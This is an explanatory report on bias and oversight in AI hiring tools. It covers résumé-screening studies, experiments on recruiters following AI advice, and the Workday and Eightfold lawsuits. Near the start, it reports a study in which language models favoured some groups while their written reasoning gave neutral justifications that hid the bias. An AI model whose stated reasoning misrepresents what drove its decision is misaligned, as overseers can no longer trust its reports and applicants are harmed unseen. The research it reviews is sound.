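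Longer prompts have produced much larger gaps. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found little bias when simple prompts told models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet not to discriminate. When the prompts also included details such as a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications, so a recruiter who read it would not have noticed the bias. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts, so their results don't show whether newer models would do better in this more realistic setting.

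Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5% by locating the pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to race or sex and shifting it to a neutral midpoint. An employer that rents a closed model can't do this itself because it has no access to the model's internals.

Whether a model favours men or women can also depend on the question it is given. GPT-4o-mini favoured women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' test, but Keita and colleagues found that it estimated higher salaries for men. They gave it and four other models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, and every model's average salary estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male version. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and also in descriptions, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman. Where the researchers could detect a separate effect of the name, title and pronouns,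 it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found a similar split in older models, which were 14% more likely to hire women but mostly offered them less pay. A test of interview decisions alone would miss the lower pay.

Some employers may use a model only to summarise résumés. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million such summaries. The facts stayed largely the same when the candidate's name changed, but the evaluative language varied slightly, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulation where another model judged the summaries, this variation made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group, so an ordinary fairness audit might miss the instability.

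### Whether a tool picks good workers

Like New York's audits, these name tests don't measure whether a tool picks good employees. An employer has to validate the tool to find that out. The Uniform Guidelines allow several kinds of validation evidence, including evidence based on job performance or job content.

The freight company could test the ranker against job performance by scoring its applicants, hiring without looking at the scores so that some low scorers get jobs too, and checking a year later whether the dispatchers with high scores made fewer mistakes. It could test the ranker against job content by listing the important parts of a dispatcher's work and showing that experience in them raises an applicant's score. The second test is hard with a language model that returns only a number, because the company can't see what the score is based on.

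The National Law Review explains that the Guidelines tell employers how to justify a procedure that has an adverse impact. This leaves a large gap, because a tool with balanced selection rates does not normally need that justification, even if it is useless.

In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) issued an opinion against the Guidelines that would require less evidence even when selection rates differ. Mondaq reports that selection procedures would be presumed job-related, and employers would be liable only for "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness". According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders dispute that standard and say the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence that only one Supreme Court justice signed. The federal government's personnel office dropped the Guidelines from its hiring rules on July 31, but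 NT Lakis reports that agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed procedures.

### Neutral scores from a tool that cannot judge

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested whether chatbots that look unbiased can judge résumés at all. Webster tested thirteen versions of eight free services, using three résumés for jobs in finance, human resources and fraud prevention. Three experienced recruiters had confirmed that the candidates were strong, moderate and weak matches for their jobs.

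When Webster added names to the finance and human resources résumés, the fast version of Grok gave the same average scores as it did without names. It appeared fair on this test, but it also barely distinguished between candidates from different fields. When he scored all three résumés without names for the human resources job, Grok gave 92 to the human resources candidate, 92 to a call-centre manager and 89 to a finance manager. The fast version of ChatGPT gave them 83, 61 and 24.

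In another test, Webster wrote two résumés for a restaurant or service worker applying to be a finance director. One was a polished account of irrelevant experience, and the other was full of misplaced finance terms, such as a line about overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok gave the first 15 and the second 92. It could evidently recognise some irrelevant experience, but gave it a high score when the résumé included finance terms. The fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both résumés low scores.

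Webster calls this an "illusion of neutrality" and recommends that employers test both bias and competence before using a tool. His competence test is undemanding, because a model can recognise a finance résumé without being able to predict who will be good at the job. The study covered only three office jobs and free chatbots from 2025, so it is poor evidence about which current model is best.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés with known qualifications for 14 jobs. It found little or no bias based on candidates' names. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. When a model compared two résumés, its choice depended on which one came first. An employer therefore needs to test the kind of output it plans to use.

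### A field experiment with AI-led interviews

Tests with invented candidates can't show who would have done well in the job, because those candidates never start work. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment with a recruitment firm that followed real applicants. The experiment covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned applicants to an AI voice interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters made the hiring decision based on the interview and a standardised test.

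AI-led interviews led to 12% more job offers than human-led ones, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted worse results. The last two increases are nearly equal, which suggests that people hired after an AI-led interview were about as likely to stay for a month as those hired after a human-led one.

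The experiment provides better evidence than a résumé test, but staying for 30 days is only a rough measure of good work. It also provides little evidence about software that rejects people, because the AI only collected information. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews and that recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from them.

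### Auditing one decision at a time

Even a tool that works well on average can reject someone unfairly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a way to check individual decisions. The auditor changes the applicant's protected characteristics, such as race and sex, and any close stand-ins for them to match the advantaged group, while keeping the qualifications the same. The auditor then runs the tool again and flags the decision if the new score falls on the other side of the pass mark. The audit requires the original inputs, the pass mark and access to the same version of the model.

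In Barach's example, a person was rejected with a score of 28.1 but would have scored 66.3 and advanced if the characteristics had been changed. The example uses US census data and treats an income above $50,000 as a decision to advance. Barach trained the scoring model himself and gave it sex, race and age directly, so the results may not apply to commercial hiring software.

Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of the people the model harmed, compared with 6% if reviewers selected people by group. But he defines a harmed person as someone whose rejection becomes an acceptance when the auditor runs the tool again. An auditor who has rerun the tool for everyone can list those people directly, whose cases made up 0.9% of decisions. The comparison does not test the method against independent evidence of unfair treatment.

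Reversing all the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio for women from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below 0.8. The model also used education and working hours, which differed between the sexes, and the audit left those unchanged.

Résumés are harder to audit than census records because many details can reveal race. Karvonen and Marks found that models reacted to a mention of a historically Black college even when the résumé had no name. A single changed answer is also weak evidence of racial bias, since GPT-oss-120b changed its answer in 12% of pairs while barely favouring either group. An auditor would need to try many names on the same résumé and check whether the model favours one group overall.

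Changing the name on the freight company applicant's résumé might not change her score. She lost points because her army experience was listed under "Service", and an auditor would find the error only by moving that experience to another heading.

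## When recruiters review an AI's recommendations

Many employers rely on a person to catch a hiring tool's mistakes. The University of Washington cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. The results of two large studies seem to conflict on how much that review helps. In an American experiment, people reproduced an AI's racial bias almost exactly. At a Danish recruitment agency, recruiters partly corrected the gender imbalance in an AI's suggestions, and the lists they made with its help were more balanced than those of recruiters working alone.

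### An experiment in which people copied the AI

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people in the United States choose candidates for 16 occupations, from usher and housekeeper to nurse practitioner and sales engineer. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. For each job they had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Their names and club memberships signalled their race.

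The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant picked him. A separate group had rated the work histories of the other four as about equally good. In each of the 1,526 remaining scenarios, the participant had therefore left out one of these four men, and the researchers examined whether he was White.

The AI was simulated, so the researchers could set its bias themselves. In the first scenario it gave no advice. In the others it recommended one candidate from each group (neutral), favoured one group at rates based on three real models (moderate bias), or recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other (severe bias). These are the results for the eight well-paid occupations:

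| AI's advice | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants picked more White candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

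The 90% is the share of scenarios in which participants picked two White men and one other candidate, not any one candidate's chance of an interview. Severe bias had a slightly weaker effect in the low-paid occupations, where the figures were 85% and 14%. For those jobs, participants picked more White men 41% of the time without AI and 54% of the time with neutral advice, but the difference was not significant.

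Participants who called the AI's recommendations poor still shifted towards the candidates it favoured. Those who said the advice was unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when severe bias matched a common stereotype, such as one linking White men with well-paid jobs, but by 49% when it went against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice bias more easily when it takes a familiar form.

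Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly a person sorts words and pictures when, for example, White people and high status share a key. Employers often use such tests in unconscious bias training. Participants who took it first chose candidates who went against the stereotype, such as Black men for well-paid jobs, about 13% more often.

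The University of Washington describes this as a 13% drop in bias, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The figure also pools scenarios with and without AI, so it doesn't show that the test helps people resist biased advice.

### A recruitment agency where people corrected it

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 real jobs over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contact 15 to 25 people about each vacancy. Since 2023, software has started by showing them a list of 100 suggested candidates, which they can use or skip. The recruiters checked the list for 37,070 of the jobs and skipped it for the other 21,695. The search results hide candidates'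 names, photos, dates of birth and sex.

To measure balance, Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women with CVs online by the rate for men. This is an impact ratio with men always as the comparison group, so a figure above 1 means a higher rate for women. The averages were:

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
| --- | --- |
| The AI's top suggestions, as many as the recruiter contacted for that job | 0.699 |
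| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Contacted after further searching, by recruiters who had checked the list | 0.876 |
| All those contacted by recruiters who had checked the list | 0.854 |

The combined process therefore scored 0.041 higher than recruiters working alone. The paper's text gives the difference as 0.063, but that is the gap between the further searches and recruiters working alone.

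Comparing the AI's suggestions with the recruiters' choices for the same jobs gives the best evidence that review changed the outcome. Where recruiters checked the list, the AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710, and the people the recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791. The recruiters closed a little over a quarter of the gap between the AI's suggestions and equal rates, which would be a ratio of 1.

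The ratio also rose with the attention recruiters gave candidates on the list, from 0.650 for those they saw to 0.743 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.791 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer scrutiny made the choices fairer. But recruiters probably spend more time on candidates they already like, so these figures can't show that the extra time caused the improvement.

None of these ratios reached 1, although that alone doesn't prove bias. They compare all the women and men with CVs online, whatever their occupation, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if every recruiter were fair. Kaya and Bogers found that the ratio varied by occupation. It was only 0.73 in childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs, but 1.39 in executive management, where men had 75%.

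Jobindex has data on how candidates reply when a recruiter contacts them, but not on who eventually got the jobs. More balanced lists did not get fewer positive replies.

### Why the results differ

The participants in the Washington experiment had little reason to reject the AI's advice. The four qualified candidates were equally good and the participants had to drop one, so dropping someone the AI hadn't recommended was as sensible as any other choice. Following the AI put one group at a disadvantage, but it didn't lower the quality of the people they picked. Real candidates differ, so a Jobindex recruiter who opened a CV could find a good reason to disagree with the AI.

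Participants had to choose from five résumés, but recruiters who didn't like the AI's list could search the whole database, and these further searches produced the most balanced results. Kaya and Bogers believe that seeing the list first improved the searches, though they can't say how. The list may have already included many of the most obvious male candidates, leaving fewer for the recruiters to find.

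Hiding names and photos makes it harder for recruiters to favour men directly, but it doesn't show why they departed from the AI's list. A recruiter who copied the list would reproduce its imbalance even without knowing anyone's sex. In the Washington experiment, participants saw signs of race but showed no clear preference without biased advice, so the advice was the main source of bias in their choices.

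Wilson and colleagues found no sign that people with hiring experience resisted the AI better, so expertise may not explain the difference between Jobindex's recruiters, who do this for a living, and the Washington participants, most of whom did not. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested professionals directly in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They had 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of real people, and paid them according to how well one of the people they chose had done in a task.

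Some of the professionals had no AI, some had one that ignored sex and nationality, and some had one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals using the discriminatory AI favoured men, whereas those without AI favoured women.

These professionals relied on the AI much less than the Washington participants did. Even when it rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Expertise may make people less likely to follow advice, but the AI's bias still affected these professionals' choices.

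Finally, Jobindex's recruiters decided when to use the AI, often based on the industry or how hard the job was to fill, so the jobs where they used it may have differed from the rest in ways that affect the ratio. The ratio for the AI's suggestions was 0.710 for jobs where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for jobs where they skipped it. The gap of about 0.03 between the two groups existed before recruiters chose any candidates, and it could account for most of the combined process's 0.041 advantage over recruiters working alone. To find out whether the AI helped, Jobindex would have to randomly choose which jobs come with a list.

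### Whether better advice makes people careless

A reviewer who trusts the AI has less reason to check it. Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, uses a simple model to show how a more accurate tool could lead to worse decisions. Suppose checking an application always gives the right answer, but takes so much effort that a recruiter will do it only if the risk that the AI is wrong is above 20%. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the risk is 25%, so the recruiter checks every application and gets them all right. If the AI improves to 85%, the risk falls to 15%, so the recruiter stops checking and 15% of the decisions are wrong.

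Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and picked out the people who were good at maths. The applications described real people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75%, 85% or 99% of the time. They knew how accurate it was and practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

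Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with 19 seconds for those with the 85% AI and 20 for those with none. They also followed the AI's advice less often. The extra time made little difference to their accuracy, which was about 75%, compared with 74% for recruiters with the 85% AI and 72% for those with none. The one-point difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which also counted recruiters' confidence, the group with the 75% AI did better, but the difference was only borderline significant.

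HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls these results "clear and striking", which is fair for the time recruiters spent but too strong for their accuracy. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson and would leave recruiters out of a simple prediction like this one. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time if recruiters had accepted all of its advice, so their changes made the decisions worse.

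Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy explains the difference in effort. The instructions said the 85% tool had performed "very well" and the 75% tool "well", so the recruiters may have responded to the praise.

His argument for removing the reviewer applies when the AI's accuracy is known and the reviewer has nothing to add. The recruiters in this experiment had only a few details about each person and no way to test anyone's maths. An employer that has never validated its tool doesn't know whether the tool would do better alone. Even an accurate tool can miss something a person would see at once, such as the army experience on the freight company applicant's résumé.

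### Recruiters who feel in control

The reviewers in these studies could see the AI's recommendation and reject it. Generative AI can also affect a decision through the material a recruiter uses to make it. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), an interview study of 22 American recruiters who use tools such as ChatGPT, calls the AI an "invisible architect" of the decision. The recruiters overwhelmingly said that they made the decisions and that the AI only did routine work, but that work included writing job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and summarising résumés and interviews.

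One recruiter puts AI summaries of interviews in the file for the hiring manager, and says people very rarely go back to the transcript. Another moves candidates to the interview stage "almost blindly" once a bot has approved them, but still feels in control because she is responsible for the result. A third sees no need to double-check the candidates her filter removes.

A recruitment director described a team that used an AI-written scoring guide without noticing that its seventh item didn't belong. The interviewers hadn't asked candidates about it. Even a reviewer who carefully scored every candidate with that guide would have produced a bad ranking, and would have had no AI recommendation to disagree with.

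Some recruiters had little choice about using AI. One said her company had made AI use a corporate goal for the following year, and others used it to cope with the many applications that candidates had written with AI. Several no longer trusted polished résumés, so they relied on instinct, which can introduce other biases. Junior recruiters worried about their skills, and one was trying to depend less on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it.

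The interviews show how AI can influence a decision without the recruiter noticing, but not how often this happens or whether it changed who got hired. Surati and colleagues looked specifically for recruiters who use generative AI, and most of those they contacted did not take part.

### Working conditions that make review useful

No study has compared these working conditions directly, but together the findings suggest that reviewers need information or options the AI doesn't provide. Jobindex's recruiters had full CVs and a searchable database, but a hiring manager who sees only an AI summary can do little more than approve it.

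Reviewers also need enough time to use that information. The Washington participants had less than a minute per résumé, a limit the researchers chose to match the pace of real screening. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers suspect this explains some of the large monthly swings in their results.

Reviewers may benefit from forming their own opinion first. Surati and colleagues suggest that recruiters explain their reasoning before they see the AI's output, and the HBS AI Institute also recommends having people engage with a case before the recommendation appears. A written first opinion would also improve the audit trail by showing whether the reviewer changed their mind after seeing the AI's advice.

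Reviewers need to know when they may overrule the AI and whether they were right to do so. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for clearer guidance and more feedback, and said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An employer that wants its recruiters to challenge unfair advice therefore has to tell them to. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that reviewers should see data on their own performance and possible biases. Jobindex's recruiters get some feedback because they can see how many of the people they contact respond positively.

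The employer should also check whether review changes any decisions. Kaya and Bogers could compare the AI's suggestions with the recruiters' choices because Jobindex logs which candidates each recruiter views, opens and contacts. If records show that reviewers almost always follow the AI's advice, the employer should test them on some cases where the advice is known to be wrong. Frequent changes don't prove that the review is good either. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study made an accurate AI's decisions worse.

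Reviewers must also see some of the people the tool rejects. The freight company's recruiter opens only the 70 résumés that score 70 or more, so she can turn down applicants the ranker overrated but can't consider those it wrongly scored below 70. If she also read 20 of the other 130 at random, without seeing their scores, she might notice that the ranker skips the heading "Service". But she would have only about a 15% chance of opening any particular résumé, so the army dispatcher would probably still be rejected.

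## What rejected applicants can find out: the Workday and Eightfold lawsuits

The army dispatcher could sue, but first she would have to find out whose software scored her and how it rated her résumé. Two lawsuits in California show how hard that is. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023, applicants say that a vendor's screening tools discriminate against them, but the two sides are still arguing about which applicants the tools scored. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which began in January 2026, applicants say that an old consumer law already entitles them to see such scores and dispute them. No court has found that either company's tools discriminate, and the Eightfold case doesn't depend on whether Eightfold's do.

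### What Derek Mobley could see from outside

Workday sells software for managing staff, including the web pages on which people apply for jobs. Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. He says he applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m. Another was at Hewlett Packard, where he says he was already doing much the same work as a contractor.

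At that stage, Judge Rita Lin had to accept these allegations as true and decide only whether discrimination was plausible. She found that it was, likening Mobley's record to that of a hundred qualified applicants like him all being rejected by a single employer.

That comparison favors Mobley. A hundred people would send different résumés, but his applications probably had a lot in common, so one flaw unrelated to race, age or disability could have caused every rejection. The email at 1:50 a.m. suggests that a computer rejected him, but it doesn't show whose rule the computer was applying.

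### How a software vendor can count as an employer

American laws against job discrimination mainly bind employers, and Workday argued that it is only a software vendor. But the federal laws Mobley relied on define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have delegated to it a traditional part of their role, such as rejecting candidates.

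At the hearing, the judge asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and doesn't tell the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening before anyone could sue it for intentional discrimination. Unless the vendor could be held liable, nobody in this example would be liable for intentional discrimination.

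Under Lin's reasoning, not every vendor is an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has no part in the decision. She treated Workday differently because Mobley alleged that its tools recommend some candidates and reject others.

She dismissed his claim that Workday is an employment agency, because he had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because he had alleged no facts about Workday's intent. His federal case therefore depends on disparate impact.

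### Who belongs to the age collective

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite others to join his age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) created a collective, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. It is open to applicants aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software since then. At this stage, Mobley only had to plausibly allege that the members' claims had enough in common, and Workday could ask Lin to reconsider once both sides had gathered evidence.

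To belong, an applicant must meet three conditions:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

Workday said nobody could belong to the group, because it doesn't recommend candidates. Judge Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Someone rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. She left the two sides to work out whether someone rated "fair" would count too.

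Applicants screened only on criteria the employer chose do not belong to the collective, even if Workday's software rejected them. Lin again compared such screening to using a spreadsheet. But an applicant can belong even if the employer paid little attention to the AI's rating, because the alleged harm is having to compete on unequal terms.

Mobley's 1:50 a.m. rejection email could have looked the same whether or not Workday's AI contributed to the decision. If the employer had set the software to reject anyone without a certain licence, he was rejected on the employer's criterion alone. Workday's AI did contribute if the employer had set the software to reject everyone rated "low".

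### Who holds the records

Workday has the model and can see which customers have switched on its AI features. Employers choose their own criteria and which features to use. Workday stores the applications, but its contracts forbid it to look at applicants' confidential data unless a court orders it to. With a customer's consent, it can look up the rating that Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant.

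On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not have to give the plaintiffs its customers' applicant data. A party to a federal lawsuit only has to hand over what it possesses or controls, and CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that under Workday's contract the customers own their content. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, the contract's exception for court orders didn't help the plaintiffs because it gives Workday no right to obtain the data on demand. Meanwhile, some of the outside organisations that the plaintiffs had subpoenaed were telling them to ask Workday, and Beeler encouraged everyone to work together.

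The plaintiffs' lawyers caused some of the delay. They received Workday's customer list in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed anyone on it three months later. Lin wrote in the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

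Beeler also let Workday keep its bias tests secret. Workday said its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice, and it had not submitted the data to a regulator, so attorney-client privilege applied. Applicants can learn from Workday's "AI Fact Sheet" that the company tests for bias, but they can't learn the results, because Beeler held that mentioning the tests there did not waive the privilege.

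Maatman and colleagues, who work at a law firm, advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing for the same reason. That protects the company, but outsiders then can't use the tests as independent evidence. A New York audit must produce a public summary, though it would not cover age.

The plaintiffs did win access to reports on its workforce that Workday had prepared for the government. Beeler found the reports relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities, because Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring.

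### Tracing one rejection

To show why an employer rejected one applicant, a lawyer would need most of an audit trail, and would have to get it from at least two companies.

| Question | Record needed | Who would have to produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was an AI feature switched on? | The employer's settings on the day she applied | Workday or the employer |
| What did the tool read? | Her application and the skills the tool found in it | The employer |
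| How did the tool rate her? | Her rating | The employer, or Workday with the employer's consent |
| Why did she get that rating? | The model version and how it compares skills | Workday |
| Did the employer's own rule reject her? | Its screening questions and cut-offs | The employer |
| Did a person consider her? | A log of who opened the application, and any notes | The employer |
| Did older applicants do worse? | Ratings, results and ages for all applicants | Every employer that used the feature |

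The court's orders describe who controls the settings, applications and ratings. The rest of the table is inferred from who creates each record, and some employers may not have kept theirs.

The plaintiffs need the last row most, because a disparate impact claim is about how a practice affects a group. According to the District Court's 2025 order, applicants can seek to stop a discriminatory practice without showing that they were qualified or would have got the job. Their qualifications could matter later if they ask for damages, which would make each person's records important.

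Age is also hard to establish. Lin suggested using graduation years where applications don't give an age. This would probably work for Mobley, whose résumé shows that he graduated in 1995. But the method would misclassify someone who took a degree at 45 and fail for people who leave the year out. Workday says some of the plaintiffs omitted signs of their age.

### The June 2026 ruling

By 2026, three more named plaintiffs had joined Mobley, and the suit included new claims under California law. On June 22, Lin allowed the California claims to go ahead, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, so state law can apply even to applicants who live elsewhere. Lin also held that Workday is responsible for its own part in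 the decisions, so its liability does not depend on whether its customers are liable.

She let one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, continue with a disability claim. Hughes alleges that hiring tools can treat medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery as signs of illness. According to HR Dive, the conditions at issue include cancer and asthma.

Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans. She also rejected an argument that Workday was liable as an employer because it had used the tools to choose its own staff. Both the claim and the argument went beyond the changes she had allowed the plaintiffs to make to their complaint. None of these rulings decided whether the tools discriminate.

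### The fight over the group claims

More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. The plaintiffs now also want nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which Workday says could include millions of applicants. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed the classes and asked Lin to break up the collective (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). If Lin breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

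Workday says three very different features are at issue: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which rates how well an application fits a job; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them using different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says "there is no evidence" its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the collective's members. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained didn't include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

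The plaintiffs have to fill these serious gaps, but some of the missing evidence is in customer data that they asked Workday for and didn't get.

Workday also says that 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' statements had switched on one of the three features and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants described the same rejections or silence from both groups. Fewer than one in five of these employers could have used the challenged AI, so a rejection through Workday is poor evidence that AI played any part.

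But the comparison doesn't rule out age bias in the tools, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will describe rejections whether or not the employer used AI. To measure the tools' effect, an expert would need to compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at employers with the features and at employers without them.

### Whether the age law covers applicants

The collective also depends on the unsettled question of whether one clause of the Age Discrimination in Employment Act covers job applicants. The clause forbids an employer to classify "his employees" in ways that would deprive "any individual" of job opportunities because of age. One reading is that it protects only current employees, because the matching clause in Title VII, the federal law on race, sex and certain other traits, mentions applicants and this one does not. The other reading is that it also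 protects applicants, because an applicant is an individual and a biased hiring test deprives that person of an opportunity.

Two federal appeals courts have ruled against applicants on this question, the Eleventh Circuit in 2016 and the Seventh in 2019. Lin sided with applicants in a footnote to the 2024 order, following a 2017 decision by another judge in her district. Workday raised the issue again, arguing that Congress had considered and failed to pass amendments to cover applicants, but Lin rejected that argument in March 2026, HR Dive reports. AARP, which represents older Americans, supports the applicants' position, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

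In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, because she thought an early appeal would not advance the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A later appeal could still defeat the federal age claim after years of work on the evidence. The age claims under California law don't rest on the same clause.

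### The federal memo against disparate impact

Mobley's race claim relies on Title VII, the law addressed in the Justice Department's June opinion against disparate-impact liability. That opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argues that unequal results should lead to liability only when they point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Its main example of an employer giving in to the threat of disparate-impact claims is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better.

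Under the 1991 version of Title VII, a plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that causes a smaller disparity.

The Justice Department's lawyers would lower the employer's burden. They would also require the plaintiff to show from the start that the practice itself caused the disparity, and to give specific evidence of a better alternative.

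Early proof would be especially difficult for someone like Mobley. Lin let him proceed largely because of his many rejections and the timing of some emails. Under the Justice Department's approach, he would have to show that Workday's tools caused a disparity before he could use the court's powers to get the records that might prove it.

The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, so Lin doesn't have to follow it. It also interprets Title VII, not the age law the collective relies on. But Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. If they stop, there will be fewer results to show whether a tool is biased.

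### Kistler v. Eightfold and the right to dispute a score

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, Californians with backgrounds in science and technology, applied for jobs through Eightfold's hiring platform in 2025. Neither got an interview, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kistler v Eightfold AI Inc*, which lists Microsoft, PayPal and Starbucks among the platform's users. Their lawsuit is about access to information. According to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), they argue that Eightfold's "Match Score" is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That 1970 law also covers the background checks that employers buy.

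Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold scraped personal data on more than a billion workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law*. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the platform allegedly labels people "team player" or "introvert" before any human reads their applications. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs say nobody told them about a report on them, asked their permission or gave them a chance to dispute it.

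If the score is a consumer report, an employer needs the applicant's permission to obtain it. Before rejecting her because of the score, the employer must send her a copy of the report and wait a reasonable time. If it then rejects her, it must send a second notice. She can dispute inaccurate information with the company that produced the report, which must investigate.

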